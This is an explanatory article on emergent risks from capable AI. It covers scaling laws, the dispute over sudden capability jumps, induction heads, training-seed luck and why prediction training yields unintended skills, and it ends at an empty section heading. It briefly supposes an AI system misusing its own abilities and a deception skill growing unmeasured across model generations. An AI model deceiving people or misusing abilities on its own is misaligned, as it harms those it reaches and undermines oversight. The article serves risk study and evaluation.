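# Emergent risks from capable AI systems: how unplanned harmful abilities arise, are misused and are found before release

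## What an emergent risk is

An emergent risk is a risk of harm from an ability that the developer of an AI system did not intend and may not have foreseen. Persuasion is one example. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared general-purpose chat models with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, in typed conversations about British policy. The models shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, although companies sell such models mainly as tools for writing, programming and answering questions.

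A model that writes good code may also be good at finding flaws in other people's code, which helps with hacking, and a model that has learned a lot of biology may be able to help someone troubleshoot dangerous laboratory work. These abilities can arise without any developer wanting them, because of the way developers make these systems.

### How a language model comes by its abilities

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word that could come next. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of words of text through the network, most of it from the internet. At each position, a procedure called backpropagation compares the network's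 probabilities with the word that actually came next and calculates how to adjust each parameter to make that word slightly more probable.

Pre-training loss tracks how well the network predicts the next word. If the network gave probability p to the word that came next, the loss for that word is −log p. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The model's loss is the average over a long stretch of text, and lower is better. Researchers usually compute it on text kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorising.

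Scale means the size of the training run. Researchers usually measure it in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, which grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. Loss falls with scale in a remarkably regular way. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describe the relation as a power law, roughly

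loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

where C is compute and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller runs. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. If b were 0.05, to take a number for illustration, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11 percent. A formula of this kind is a scaling law. Ganguli and colleagues compare parameters, data and compute to the ingredients of a chemical reaction: more of one does little good if another runs short.

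Scaling laws gave companies a reason to spend on larger training runs by letting them estimate in advance how much a model would improve. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, plots the resulting growth in compute. Before 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models), the compute used to train language models grew tenfold about every five years. Since then it has grown tenfold about every 1.2 years.

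A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives and is not much use as an assistant. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills. It includes fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a good score. At this stage developers do aim for particular behaviours and skills, such as following instructions, writing working code or refusing certain requests.

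Developers don't write a language model's abilities in by hand. In an explainer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes these abilities as "discovered, not designed" and compares building a model with building a car. People design a car part by part, so an engineer can say what each part does and replace a broken one. The designers of a language model choose the structure of the network and the rule by which it learns from data. The result is billions of random-looking numbers, and no one can tell by reading them whether the model can do long division or write a convincing fraudulent email.

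A developer can only loosely predict a model's abilities from its loss. Models with lower loss do better on most tasks on average, but the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any single task accounts for a tiny part of that text. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. The developer therefore has to train the model and then test it to find out what it can do.

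Language models are hard to test because people can type anything into them, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone happens to enter a request that calls for it. To illustrate this, Ganguli and colleagues had their models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task the researchers believed no language model should do. They used records drawn from a dataset covering more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Language models were not in use for this purpose, and nobody could have said how well they would do before someone tested them.

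A test score is also an imperfect guide to the ability behind it. Kearns notes that the questions may have leaked into the training text, the answer key may contain mistakes, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's results considerably. CSET adds that a test can generally show that a model has an ability but cannot show that it lacks one.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

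People who call an ability emergent may mean that it appeared suddenly as models grew, that nobody trained for it, or that nobody predicted it. They often mean two of these at once without noticing. *Computer Audition* (2024), a paper on machine learning for sound, combines the first two meanings when it defines emergence as the sudden appearance, with scale, of abilities "that the model was not explicitly trained for". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reviews the literature and finds that some papers use the word for jumps in accuracy and others for untrained abilities, and that both uses also involve surprise.

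The standard example of suddenness is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2020. Ganguli and colleagues report that every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 percent and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 percent. Researchers dispute whether this is a real jump or a product of how the sums are marked. Nobody had trained the models specifically to add, and few people expected the ability, so all three meanings seem to apply here, which is perhaps why they are so easy to confuse.

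A change can be sudden without being unexpected, though. Krakauer and colleagues mention a computer program that does not work at all until the programmer adds its final control loop. The change happens in one step, but the programmer intended and fully expected it.

An ability that nobody trained for need not appear in a jump. Researchers trained a small network called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found inside it what appeared to be a representation of the board, which they had never shown it. They did not compare models of different sizes, so they did not observe a jump with size. However, Krakauer and colleagues note a later study that interpreted the apparent board model as a large collection of rules of thumb, and they see little evidence that the network relies on this model to pick legal moves. In a more practical example, Ganguli and colleagues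 found that language models could act as simple recommendation systems with hardly any training data for the purpose. The models got better at this as they grew, which the researchers present as an example of smooth improvement.

Failure of prediction is different again because it depends partly on who is predicting. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has run forecasting competitions on AI progress with real money at stake. CSET reports that in 2021 the forecasters badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, but that their 2022 forecasts for the following year were much closer. The organisers had named the tasks beforehand, so the surprise did not come from an ability that nobody had thought of. It does not imply a sudden jump in ability either. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's survey of the concept across the sciences, classes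 discontinuity as an objective feature of a system and unpredictability as a subjective one.

Each meaning matters to safety for a different reason. If an ability arrives suddenly, tests on last year's smaller model give no warning. If nobody trained for it, there may well be no test for it. If nobody predicted it, the safeguards may not be ready. An emergent risk, as defined at the outset, depends on nobody having trained for the ability and, to some extent, on nobody having predicted it. It does not depend on the ability arriving suddenly. A skill at deceiving people would be just as dangerous if it grew slowly over five generations of models while no one was measuring it. The argument over whether sudden jumps are real therefore affects how much warning developers can expect, but does not settle whether emergent risks exist.

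### Where the idea comes from

The word "emergent" came to AI from physics. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist P. W. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct the world from them. At each level of complexity, he wrote, "entirely new properties appear", and understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. His best example was superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists knew all the laws they needed to explain it about 30 years before anyone succeeded. In a later column (American Institute of Physics, 1991), Anderson called his article an early manifesto for a change in how physicists thought about complexity.

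Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They coined the term "foundation model" for a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. They call a system's behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and they say emergence causes both scientific excitement and anxiety about unanticipated consequences. Their definition is the second of the three meanings, and it does not depend on a model's size.

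The following year, Ganguli and colleagues connected these risks to model size. They argued that loss is predictable enough for companies to keep building larger models, but the specific abilities of those models are so unpredictable that nobody can say what releasing them will lead to. Their examples of abrupt change were harmless abilities such as arithmetic, but they warned that harmful abilities absent from small models might appear just as abruptly in large ones and be hard to anticipate.

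Later in 2022 Wei and colleagues, most of them then at Google, published a list of such abilities. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and most researchers now cite this definition. CSET points out that it does not require an ability to appear suddenly, although Wei and colleagues clearly did not want to count abilities that grow gradually. Taken literally, CSET observes, the definition would make basketball an emergent ability of professional players, because they did not have it at age five.

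The idea then spread faster than knowledge of its definition. CSET cites a voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that said some AI systems were teaching themselves skills no one expected, which no scientific account had ever claimed. In 2023, Stanford researchers disputed the sudden jumps in ability, and the science committee of the US House of Representatives then wrote as though the whole matter had been debunked.

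Krakauer and colleagues want "emergence" to be used as it is in complexity science, where a system shows emergence when a much shorter description of it becomes possible and still predicts what it will do. For example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and density without tracking the separate molecules. By that standard, showing emergence in a language model requires finding a new and simpler organisation at work inside the network. A jump in test scores or a researcher's surprise is not evidence of it. Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence for such organisation in language models to be suggestive but incomplete, partly because it is hard to rule out that a model has memorised something close to the test.

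Krakauer and colleagues seem right about the word "emergent", but their distinction matters less for the risk. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about growing a dangerous virus only because its training text contained a similar passage. They would deny that the ability is emergent, but the person who asked still has the answer. Memorisation does still matter, because a memorised answer will probably fail once the problem differs from the text, as often happens in real projects.

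### Ability, propensity and risk

An ability is something a system can do, given the right request and tools. A propensity is how often the system actually does it. A system can have an ability it rarely uses, as the video game AI Dungeon showed. The game's makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and in normal use it told fantasy stories. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. As Ganguli and colleagues describe it, a product that seemed to have one purpose carried the full range of GPT-3's abilities. Fine-tuning had changed what the model usually did but left most of its abilities in place.

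Much confusion about AI safety tests comes from mistaking evidence about a model's propensity for evidence about its ability, or the reverse. A hundred refusals in a row of a harmful request are evidence about a model's propensity under one style of asking. If a model argues well after researchers have told it to persuade and given it a strategy, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, the result is evidence about its ability. It doesn't show how often the model would try to change people's minds unasked.

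Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in the world outside the model. A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm if someone misused it or if the system itself used it badly. Whether it raises the risk depends partly on uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with the means they already have. CSET describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The models could discuss biology, so they had some degree of ability, but they gave no detectable uplift. They were from the generation of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the result does not carry over to later models.

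### The chain from ability to harm

Several things have to happen between a training run and an injury, and each of them gives somebody an opportunity to step in.

| Link | What happens | Who can break it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Training yields an ability | The model becomes able to do something harmful, whether or not anyone aimed at it | The developer, by leaving material out of the training text or by not training the model further |
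| Someone finds it | A tester, an ordinary user or an attacker makes the request that brings it out | The developer or a government tester, by finding it first and adding safeguards before release |
| Someone can use it | A person with bad intent gets access and gets the model to cooperate | The developer, by limiting access, training the model to refuse and watching for misuse |
| Defences fail | The target has no protection, or the protection does not hold | Software owners who repair flaws, platforms that check accounts, suppliers that screen orders for dangerous materials |
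| Harm follows | The attack, fraud or outbreak does its damage | Authorities and victims, by noticing early and containing it |

The chance of harm is the product of the chances that each of the five links holds, given that the earlier ones did. Harm occurs only if every link holds, so no single safeguard needs to be perfect.

Halving the chance at any one link often cuts the total chance by less than half. A refusal that stops half of all would-be attackers will mostly stop the less skilled ones. Those who get past it are more skilled than average and therefore more likely to get past the next defence as well, so the chance at the fourth link rises when the chance at the third falls.

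The table also assumes a human attacker. When the system itself misuses an ability, nobody needs to gain access or persuade the model, and the third link depends on the system's propensity. Account restrictions then help little, but it still helps to limit what the system can reach without a person's approval.

The second link depends largely on whether the developer finds the ability before others do. A developer who finds it before release can still choose any of the remedies further down, including not releasing the model, while one who finds it afterwards may be finding it at the same time as everybody else. According to CSET, it took almost a year after GPT-4's release for anyone to design and carry out the trials of its usefulness for biological weapons. The results were reassuring, but the public had been using the model all that time.

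How much we can rely on the fourth link depends on the ability. When a company repairs a flaw in its software, the repair protects every customer who installs it. No equivalent repair protects a person who is already talking to a very good persuader. The barriers that Hackenburg and colleagues mention, such as platforms verifying who holds an account, instead limit whom a model can reach.

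## Why an ability can seem to appear suddenly

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether jumps in test scores, such as GPT-3's in three-digit addition, reflect sudden changes in the models' abilities or the way the tests are scored. Nearly all the early evidence comes from models that companies trained between 2020 and 2022 and have since replaced, so the figures are out of date. The question still matters because the answer affects how much warning of a larger model's abilities developers can get from testing a smaller one.

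### The jumps on record

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered published results on five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. For eight tasks, they plotted each model's score against its training compute. The models had no further training for the tasks and were given few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of solved examples followed by a new question. They called an ability emergent if the score stayed near random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above it. "Sudden" here refers to the change as models get larger, not to change during one model's training.

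The paper also lists techniques that help only in large enough models, such as having the model write out its intermediate steps. The table gives a selection, with the smallest training run at which each ability appeared.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining from written working in 8-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
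| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Gaining from written reasoning in maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering truthfully where people often believe something false | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
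| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These jumps are less precise than they look on a graph, because developers train only a few sizes of each model. Gopher's largest version used about 43 times as much compute as the next largest. If the smaller version scores at chance and the larger one scores well above it, the ability may have appeared anywhere in between, quickly or slowly. At the growth rate Kearns plots, tenfold every 1.2 years, a 43-fold increase corresponds to about two years of progress in training runs. A developer who makes that increase in one step gets no warning, whether the ability would have appeared quickly or slowly.

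GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance on the task in the last row of the table, even at their largest sizes. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a differently built model of about the same size. Google then trained PaLM with the same basic design as GPT-3, and scaling it to 540 billion parameters was enough to score above chance.

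The scale at which an ability appears can also differ between models. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tests. Wei and colleagues report that on 14 of them, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not. PaLM was also trained with less compute than either. They think better training text may explain the difference. A regulator who treated the compute figures in the table as a safe limit would therefore be assuming that training methods stay as they were in 2022.

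Two of the researchers also sorted BIG-Bench's tasks by hand into those where performance jumped, those where it improved smoothly and those that no model could do. They found no clear pattern. Arithmetic, the standard example of a sudden ability, had a fairly low share of jumps. Social reasoning and emotional understanding were among the five task labels with the highest shares, which is somewhat relevant to persuasion, but most labels covered fewer than twenty tasks.

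### Steady progress on each step

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Their reasoning starts from a scaling law. Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

The probability p of the correct token is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly too. Now suppose the answer has L tokens and the researcher gives a point only if all of them are right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of a point is

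p × p × … × p = p^L

The same formula covers any task with L steps that must all succeed. The table shows what it does to a steady improvement.

| Chance of success per step | Steps right out of 10, on average | Chance of completing a 10-step task | Chance of completing a 30-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 | about one in a billion |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
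| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, with the same independent chance of success at each step. Raising that chance from 50 to 80 percent raises the success rate on the whole task from about 0.1 percent to only 11 percent. Raising it from 80 to 95 percent, an improvement half as large, brings the whole-task rate to 60 percent. One more percentage point per step adds about 0.02 points to the whole-task score when the per-step rate is 50 percent, and about 4 points when it is 90 percent. A researcher who plots only the whole-task score therefore sees a long flat line and then a steep climb, even though the average number of correct steps rose throughout.

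A short test makes the flat part of the curve look even flatter because it often misses rare successes. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the task on each try has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. A researcher would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

We can apply the formula to GPT-3's three-digit sums if we treat each answer as three independent digits, which is a simplification because some sums have four digits and a token can cover several. A score under 1 percent then corresponds to getting a single digit right less than 22 percent of the time, and scores of 8 and 80 percent correspond to 43 and 93 percent. Accuracy per digit still rises steeply, but it no longer starts near zero.

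Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden. The model gets the point only if it gives the correct option more probability than any other. If a wrong option is at 35 percent, the model's probability for the correct option can rise from 10 to 30 percent without changing the score. A small further shift then earns the full point.

### Scoring the same answers twice

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. As the models got larger, scores on the longer answers jumped when the whole answer had to be right, but the same answers improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens had to be changed, added or deleted to correct them. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than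 chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies. However, four sizes are not many for judging whether a curve is smooth, particularly as the largest model is 26 times the size of the next one.

They could not query most of the other models, so they used published BIG-Bench results. Of the 39 metrics preferred for its tasks, at most 5 showed any sign of a jump. They also used *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, in which Wei, one of the researchers whose claim they disputed, had marked by hand which tasks jumped. Of those tasks, 67 came from BIG-Bench. Two metrics, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92 percent of the BIG-Bench cases. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics overall.

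Their test on LaMDA is more convincing because only the scoring changed. BIG-Bench had published LaMDA's outputs, so they could rescore the multiple-choice tasks on which its performance had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced a sudden jump in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported one and accuracy usually rises smoothly with size. They gave a network credit only if it classified every handwritten digit in a set correctly, and the resulting curve looked much like the published ones. Chance may also have contributed to the published jumps. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations in which a jump could appear (the paper's figure is about a million,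 which looks like a mistake).

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In an appendix, they found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even in small models whose scores were still at chance. That fits badly with the version most people read, Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, which said that no model had improved smoothly on any of its three examples. But Wei and colleagues did not think scoring explained everything. Three of their tasks still jumped under metrics that give partial credit, and many jumps occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no chain of tokens to get right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is itself all-or-nothing, and that two of the usual partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, also fell sharply in simulations after a slight increase in errors per token.

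These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump, and did so in several well-known cases, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have abilities that emerge suddenly. They had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, the source of some of the most striking examples.

Later reviews have not settled the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 text, still presents both the original claim and the objection. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but rises steadily under a finer one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the metric part of the definition by requiring any claim that an ability emerged to name the series of models, the questions and the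 scoring method. That seems sensible, and it means much of the dispute is about which score we should care about.

### When only the whole task counts

Success per step is the better measure for forecasting because it shows progress long before a model first completes the whole task, and a developer can extend the curve to a larger model. The forecast will still be rough, because small errors compound over many steps. If a developer predicts 90 percent success per step and the true rate is 95 percent, the forecast for a ten-step task will be about 35 percent when the true figure is about 60 percent. Wei and colleagues also point out that loss improved steadily on their six tasks, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

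Harm often depends on completing the whole task. An intruder who gets through nine of the ten stages of breaking into a network has usually stolen nothing. In that case p^L is the actual chance that victims are harmed, not a distortion by the researcher. That chance goes from negligible to likely over a short stretch of progress, so calling the jump a mirage would be misleading. At 0.90 per step, a 32-step attack of the kind testers now simulate would succeed about 3 percent of the time; at 0.99 it would succeed about 73 percent of the time.

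Other harms have no such threshold. If a model becomes slightly better at persuading people, it persuades slightly more of them, and a campaign that reaches millions does not need to convince any particular person. Schaeffer and colleagues note that people's judgements may work by thresholds, so a gradual improvement could feel sudden to users, but they knew of no study that had measured this.

### When the steps are not independent

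All of these figures depend on the assumption that success at one step is independent of success at the next. Schaeffer and colleagues state in a footnote that this assumption is not true of language models, but defend it as an approximation that reproduces the published curves.

If the steps may not be independent, their individual chances of success only set limits on the chance of completing the whole task. The chance of success is at most that of the hardest step, and the chance of failure is at most the sum of the steps' chances of failure. For ten steps at 0.99 each, the chance of completing the task is between 0.90 and 0.99, so dependence between the steps hardly matters. For ten steps at 0.90 each, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.90.

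Failures often cluster because some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 0.99 chance of success at each step on half of the problems and a 0.81 chance on the other half. The average is 0.90, for which the formula gives 35 percent, but the model would complete about 51 percent of the tasks. Testers who multiplied average step scores would underestimate it. They would also underestimate it if an early mistake spoiled every later step, because their average would include steps taken after a mistake. The correct calculation uses the chance of success at each step given that all the earlier steps succeeded.

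Unequal steps can also cause the opposite error, where a partial-credit score makes a real jump in ability look like a small improvement. A model might always get nine steps right and always fail the tenth. Its average is again 0.90, which suggests it is close to success, but it never completes the task. When it learns the tenth step, its average rises only to 1.00, while its success rate on the whole task jumps from 0 to 100%.

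Retrying failed steps can also sharply improve performance. If a model that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time can notice a failure and repeat the step once, with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 96 percent, and its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 11 to 66 percent. One fairly modest skill, noticing mistakes, could therefore improve performance on many long tasks. A developer who had tested the steps only one at a time, without retries, would not have expected this improvement.

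### A threshold in the loss

The missing-step example raises the question of whether models ever acquire something new within a short stretch of progress. To look for this, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, ordered models by pre-training loss instead of size. Size had become a poor guide to ability because newer models were better trained. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the older 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions, though it was trained with less compute.

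Researchers trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each of the three main models about every 43 billion tokens during training and tested them on 12 sets of questions. This gave a far more detailed curve than the earlier work, which compared only a handful of model sizes. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they had been trained.

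On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and maths word problems in English and Chinese), the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. At a loss of 2.2, the probability the model gives the correct next token has a geometric average of about 11 percent.

Du and colleagues tested whether the threshold came from the choice of score. On the two exams, they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the flat stretch remained. The Brier score improved somewhat during that stretch, but only to 0.75, the score a model gets on four-option questions by giving each option a probability of 25 percent. A model that improves to this level has become less confident in wrong answers but no better at identifying the right ones. This is a substantive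 reply to Schaeffer and colleagues because it uses one of their preferred scores.

However, it covers only the exams. Du and colleagues scored the maths problems by exact match throughout, and p^L applies to word problems like these that take several steps. On the exams, the models may have learned the multiple-choice format at the threshold rather than law or medicine, since other researchers have found that MMLU scores jump when a model learns the format. But RACE, a reading-comprehension test with a very similar format, is one of the eight tests on which scores improved smoothly. Du and colleagues suspect that RACE improves early because it is easier, since the answer is in the passage the model is given.

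Even taken at face value, the finding is that improvement starts at a certain loss and then continues gradually. The 2.2 figure doesn't apply to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues add that there may not be further thresholds at lower loss.

### Circuits that form abruptly

More direct evidence of a real transition comes from inside the networks. The Anthropic study *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 language models through training, focusing on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Two heads in different layers can combine to continue a pattern. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the current word is "Mrs". The first head has already attached to each word a record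 of the word before it. The second head, called an induction head, uses these records to find the word that followed "Mrs" last time, and makes "Dursley" more probable. This works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred in training.

Induction heads formed in a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which is perhaps the first 1 or 2 percent for a large model. In the same window, the models became much better at using context, which the researchers measured by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 before the window, then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. In terms of probability, the models went from giving the later token at most 1.16 times as much as the earlier one to giving it about 1.5 times as much. Loss is a smooth score, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced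 the change.

Olsson and colleagues had good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in small models. Networks with a single layer cannot combine two heads in this way, and they never showed the improvement. When the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough, the improvement appeared. When they removed the induction heads from small networks built only of attention layers, the networks lost almost all their ability to learn from context. For large models, the researchers had only evidence that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time, sometimes based on as few as 15 saved copies of a model.

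This transition shows that a network can reorganise quickly during training while its overall loss curve has only a small bump. It happened at about the same point in models of very different sizes, so it doesn't show that a larger model will suddenly have an ability that a smaller one lacked.

Newer studies of induction heads, from 2025 and 2026, make the transition look real but less mysterious. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small network to 19 quantities that change in training. Three of them grow large and together make up an induction head, and their growth drives the drop in loss. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces which passages contributed most to the heads and finds them spread evenly over training, so a sudden change in the training text does not seem to be the cause. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked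 95 percent of the training samples in the critical window. The researchers think the influence of the text builds up steadily until it reaches a critical amount.

A sudden change can also be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a simple equation for when induction heads will form, based on how many texts the model processes at once during training and how long they are. Model size does not affect the timing. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and nobody has a similar equation for skill at deception.

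These components do not always form abruptly. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three models with about a billion active parameters each. It tracks induction heads and a second pattern, in which many heads direct their attention to the first token. The second pattern formed 10 to 20 times later in training than the induction heads. It formed sharply in one model and gradually in the other two, which differed from the first in design or training text. The theory in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) also links abruptness to design. It predicts that a network with standard attention learns to copy in one discontinuous drop in loss, while a network with a simplified, linear form of attention learns to do so more gradually.

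A change inside a network does not always show in its behaviour at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of language models, makes this point and argues that developers need to understand such transitions to predict hazardous abilities. The best-understood example so far is a component that copies words.

### The luck of the training run

Almost every curve in this debate is based on one training run at each size. Two runs with the same design and the same text differ in their random seed, a number that fixes the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add long numbers, using 200 seeds at each size to see how much the seed matters. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test used 40, so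 a network needed to learn a general method to succeed.

At many sizes, some networks had learned to add and others had not, with few in between. As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded and the average score rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success at a certain size. A researcher who trained one network per size would probably have reported a sudden ability, but might have reported a steady improvement with a different seed.

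The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so scoring did not cause this part of the effect. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where some networks learned the general method, while none with one or two layers did. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so testing a single run at each size would have put the threshold too high.

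The researchers could not afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and made 80 copies of each with the last part reset to random values. They then trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU in the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they could not produce an answer in the right format. With 10 percent, they split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent, all of them scored at least about 25 percent. The larger model reached that level consistently with 10 percent MMLU. This experiment is very different from training a frontier model from scratch, and much of the difference between the two groups came from the answer format. Still, the split also appeared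 in the loss, where a single group would produce such a pattern by chance less than one time in a thousand.

These results mean that when a small model fails a test for a dangerous ability, another training run at the same size could still produce a model that has it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a run producing the ability is 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent at four increasing sizes. If many developers each train one model per size, 10 percent of them will first find the ability at the smallest size, 27 percent at the second, 38 percent at the third and 23 percent at the largest. Each may report a sudden jump, at different sizes, although the underlying chance rose steadily.

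## How training produces abilities nobody aimed at

A network that only had to predict the next word learns to add numbers or find flaws in software partly because many skills help with prediction. Skills that a model picked up from different texts can also combine, and what it learns through reinforcement learning on one kind of work can carry over to another. Test scoring and the luck of a training run affect when researchers notice an ability, but they do not explain why the model learns it.

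### Skills that help with prediction

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Grammatically, "they" could be either group, but a human reader knows it means the councilmen. Suppose the next sentence names the group that feared violence. A network that cannot resolve the pronoun gives each group a probability of one half, and its loss on the word that names the group is 0.69. A network that has learned something about demonstrations and city councils has a loss close to zero. Backpropagation therefore strengthens whatever internal computation supplies that knowledge, although the developer never asked for it.

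The same thing happens with skills that are easier to misuse. Public code repositories contain many corrections in which a programmer describes a flaw and then writes the repaired line. A network predicts the repaired line better if it can work out what was wrong with the old one. It also predicts a good debater's reply better if it has some grasp of which objections trouble the audience.

The gains look small in the overall loss, but that is partly an illusion. Arora and Goyal use a scaling law that earlier researchers fitted to the Chinchilla models:

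loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.61 is the uncertainty in language, since even a perfect reader cannot know which of several natural words an author will choose. The rest, called excess loss, comes from the model's shortcomings. For 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.11, of which 0.50 is excess. With ten times as many of each, it gives 1.86, of which 0.25 is excess. The excess loss has halved, although total loss has fallen by only 12 percent.

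Learning a rare skill barely changes even the excess loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from one in a hundred to one half. The average loss then falls by about 0.000004, too little to see on a graph. Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that models become competent at common skills sooner than at rare ones, so specialised and dangerous knowledge should tend to arrive late, with no visible sign in the loss.

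Training a network on prediction can reward a skill without guaranteeing that the network learns it. The network gets the same reward if it produces the right word from a memorised passage or a crude rule of thumb, as the dispute over OthelloGPT's apparent board model showed.

### Combining skills learned separately

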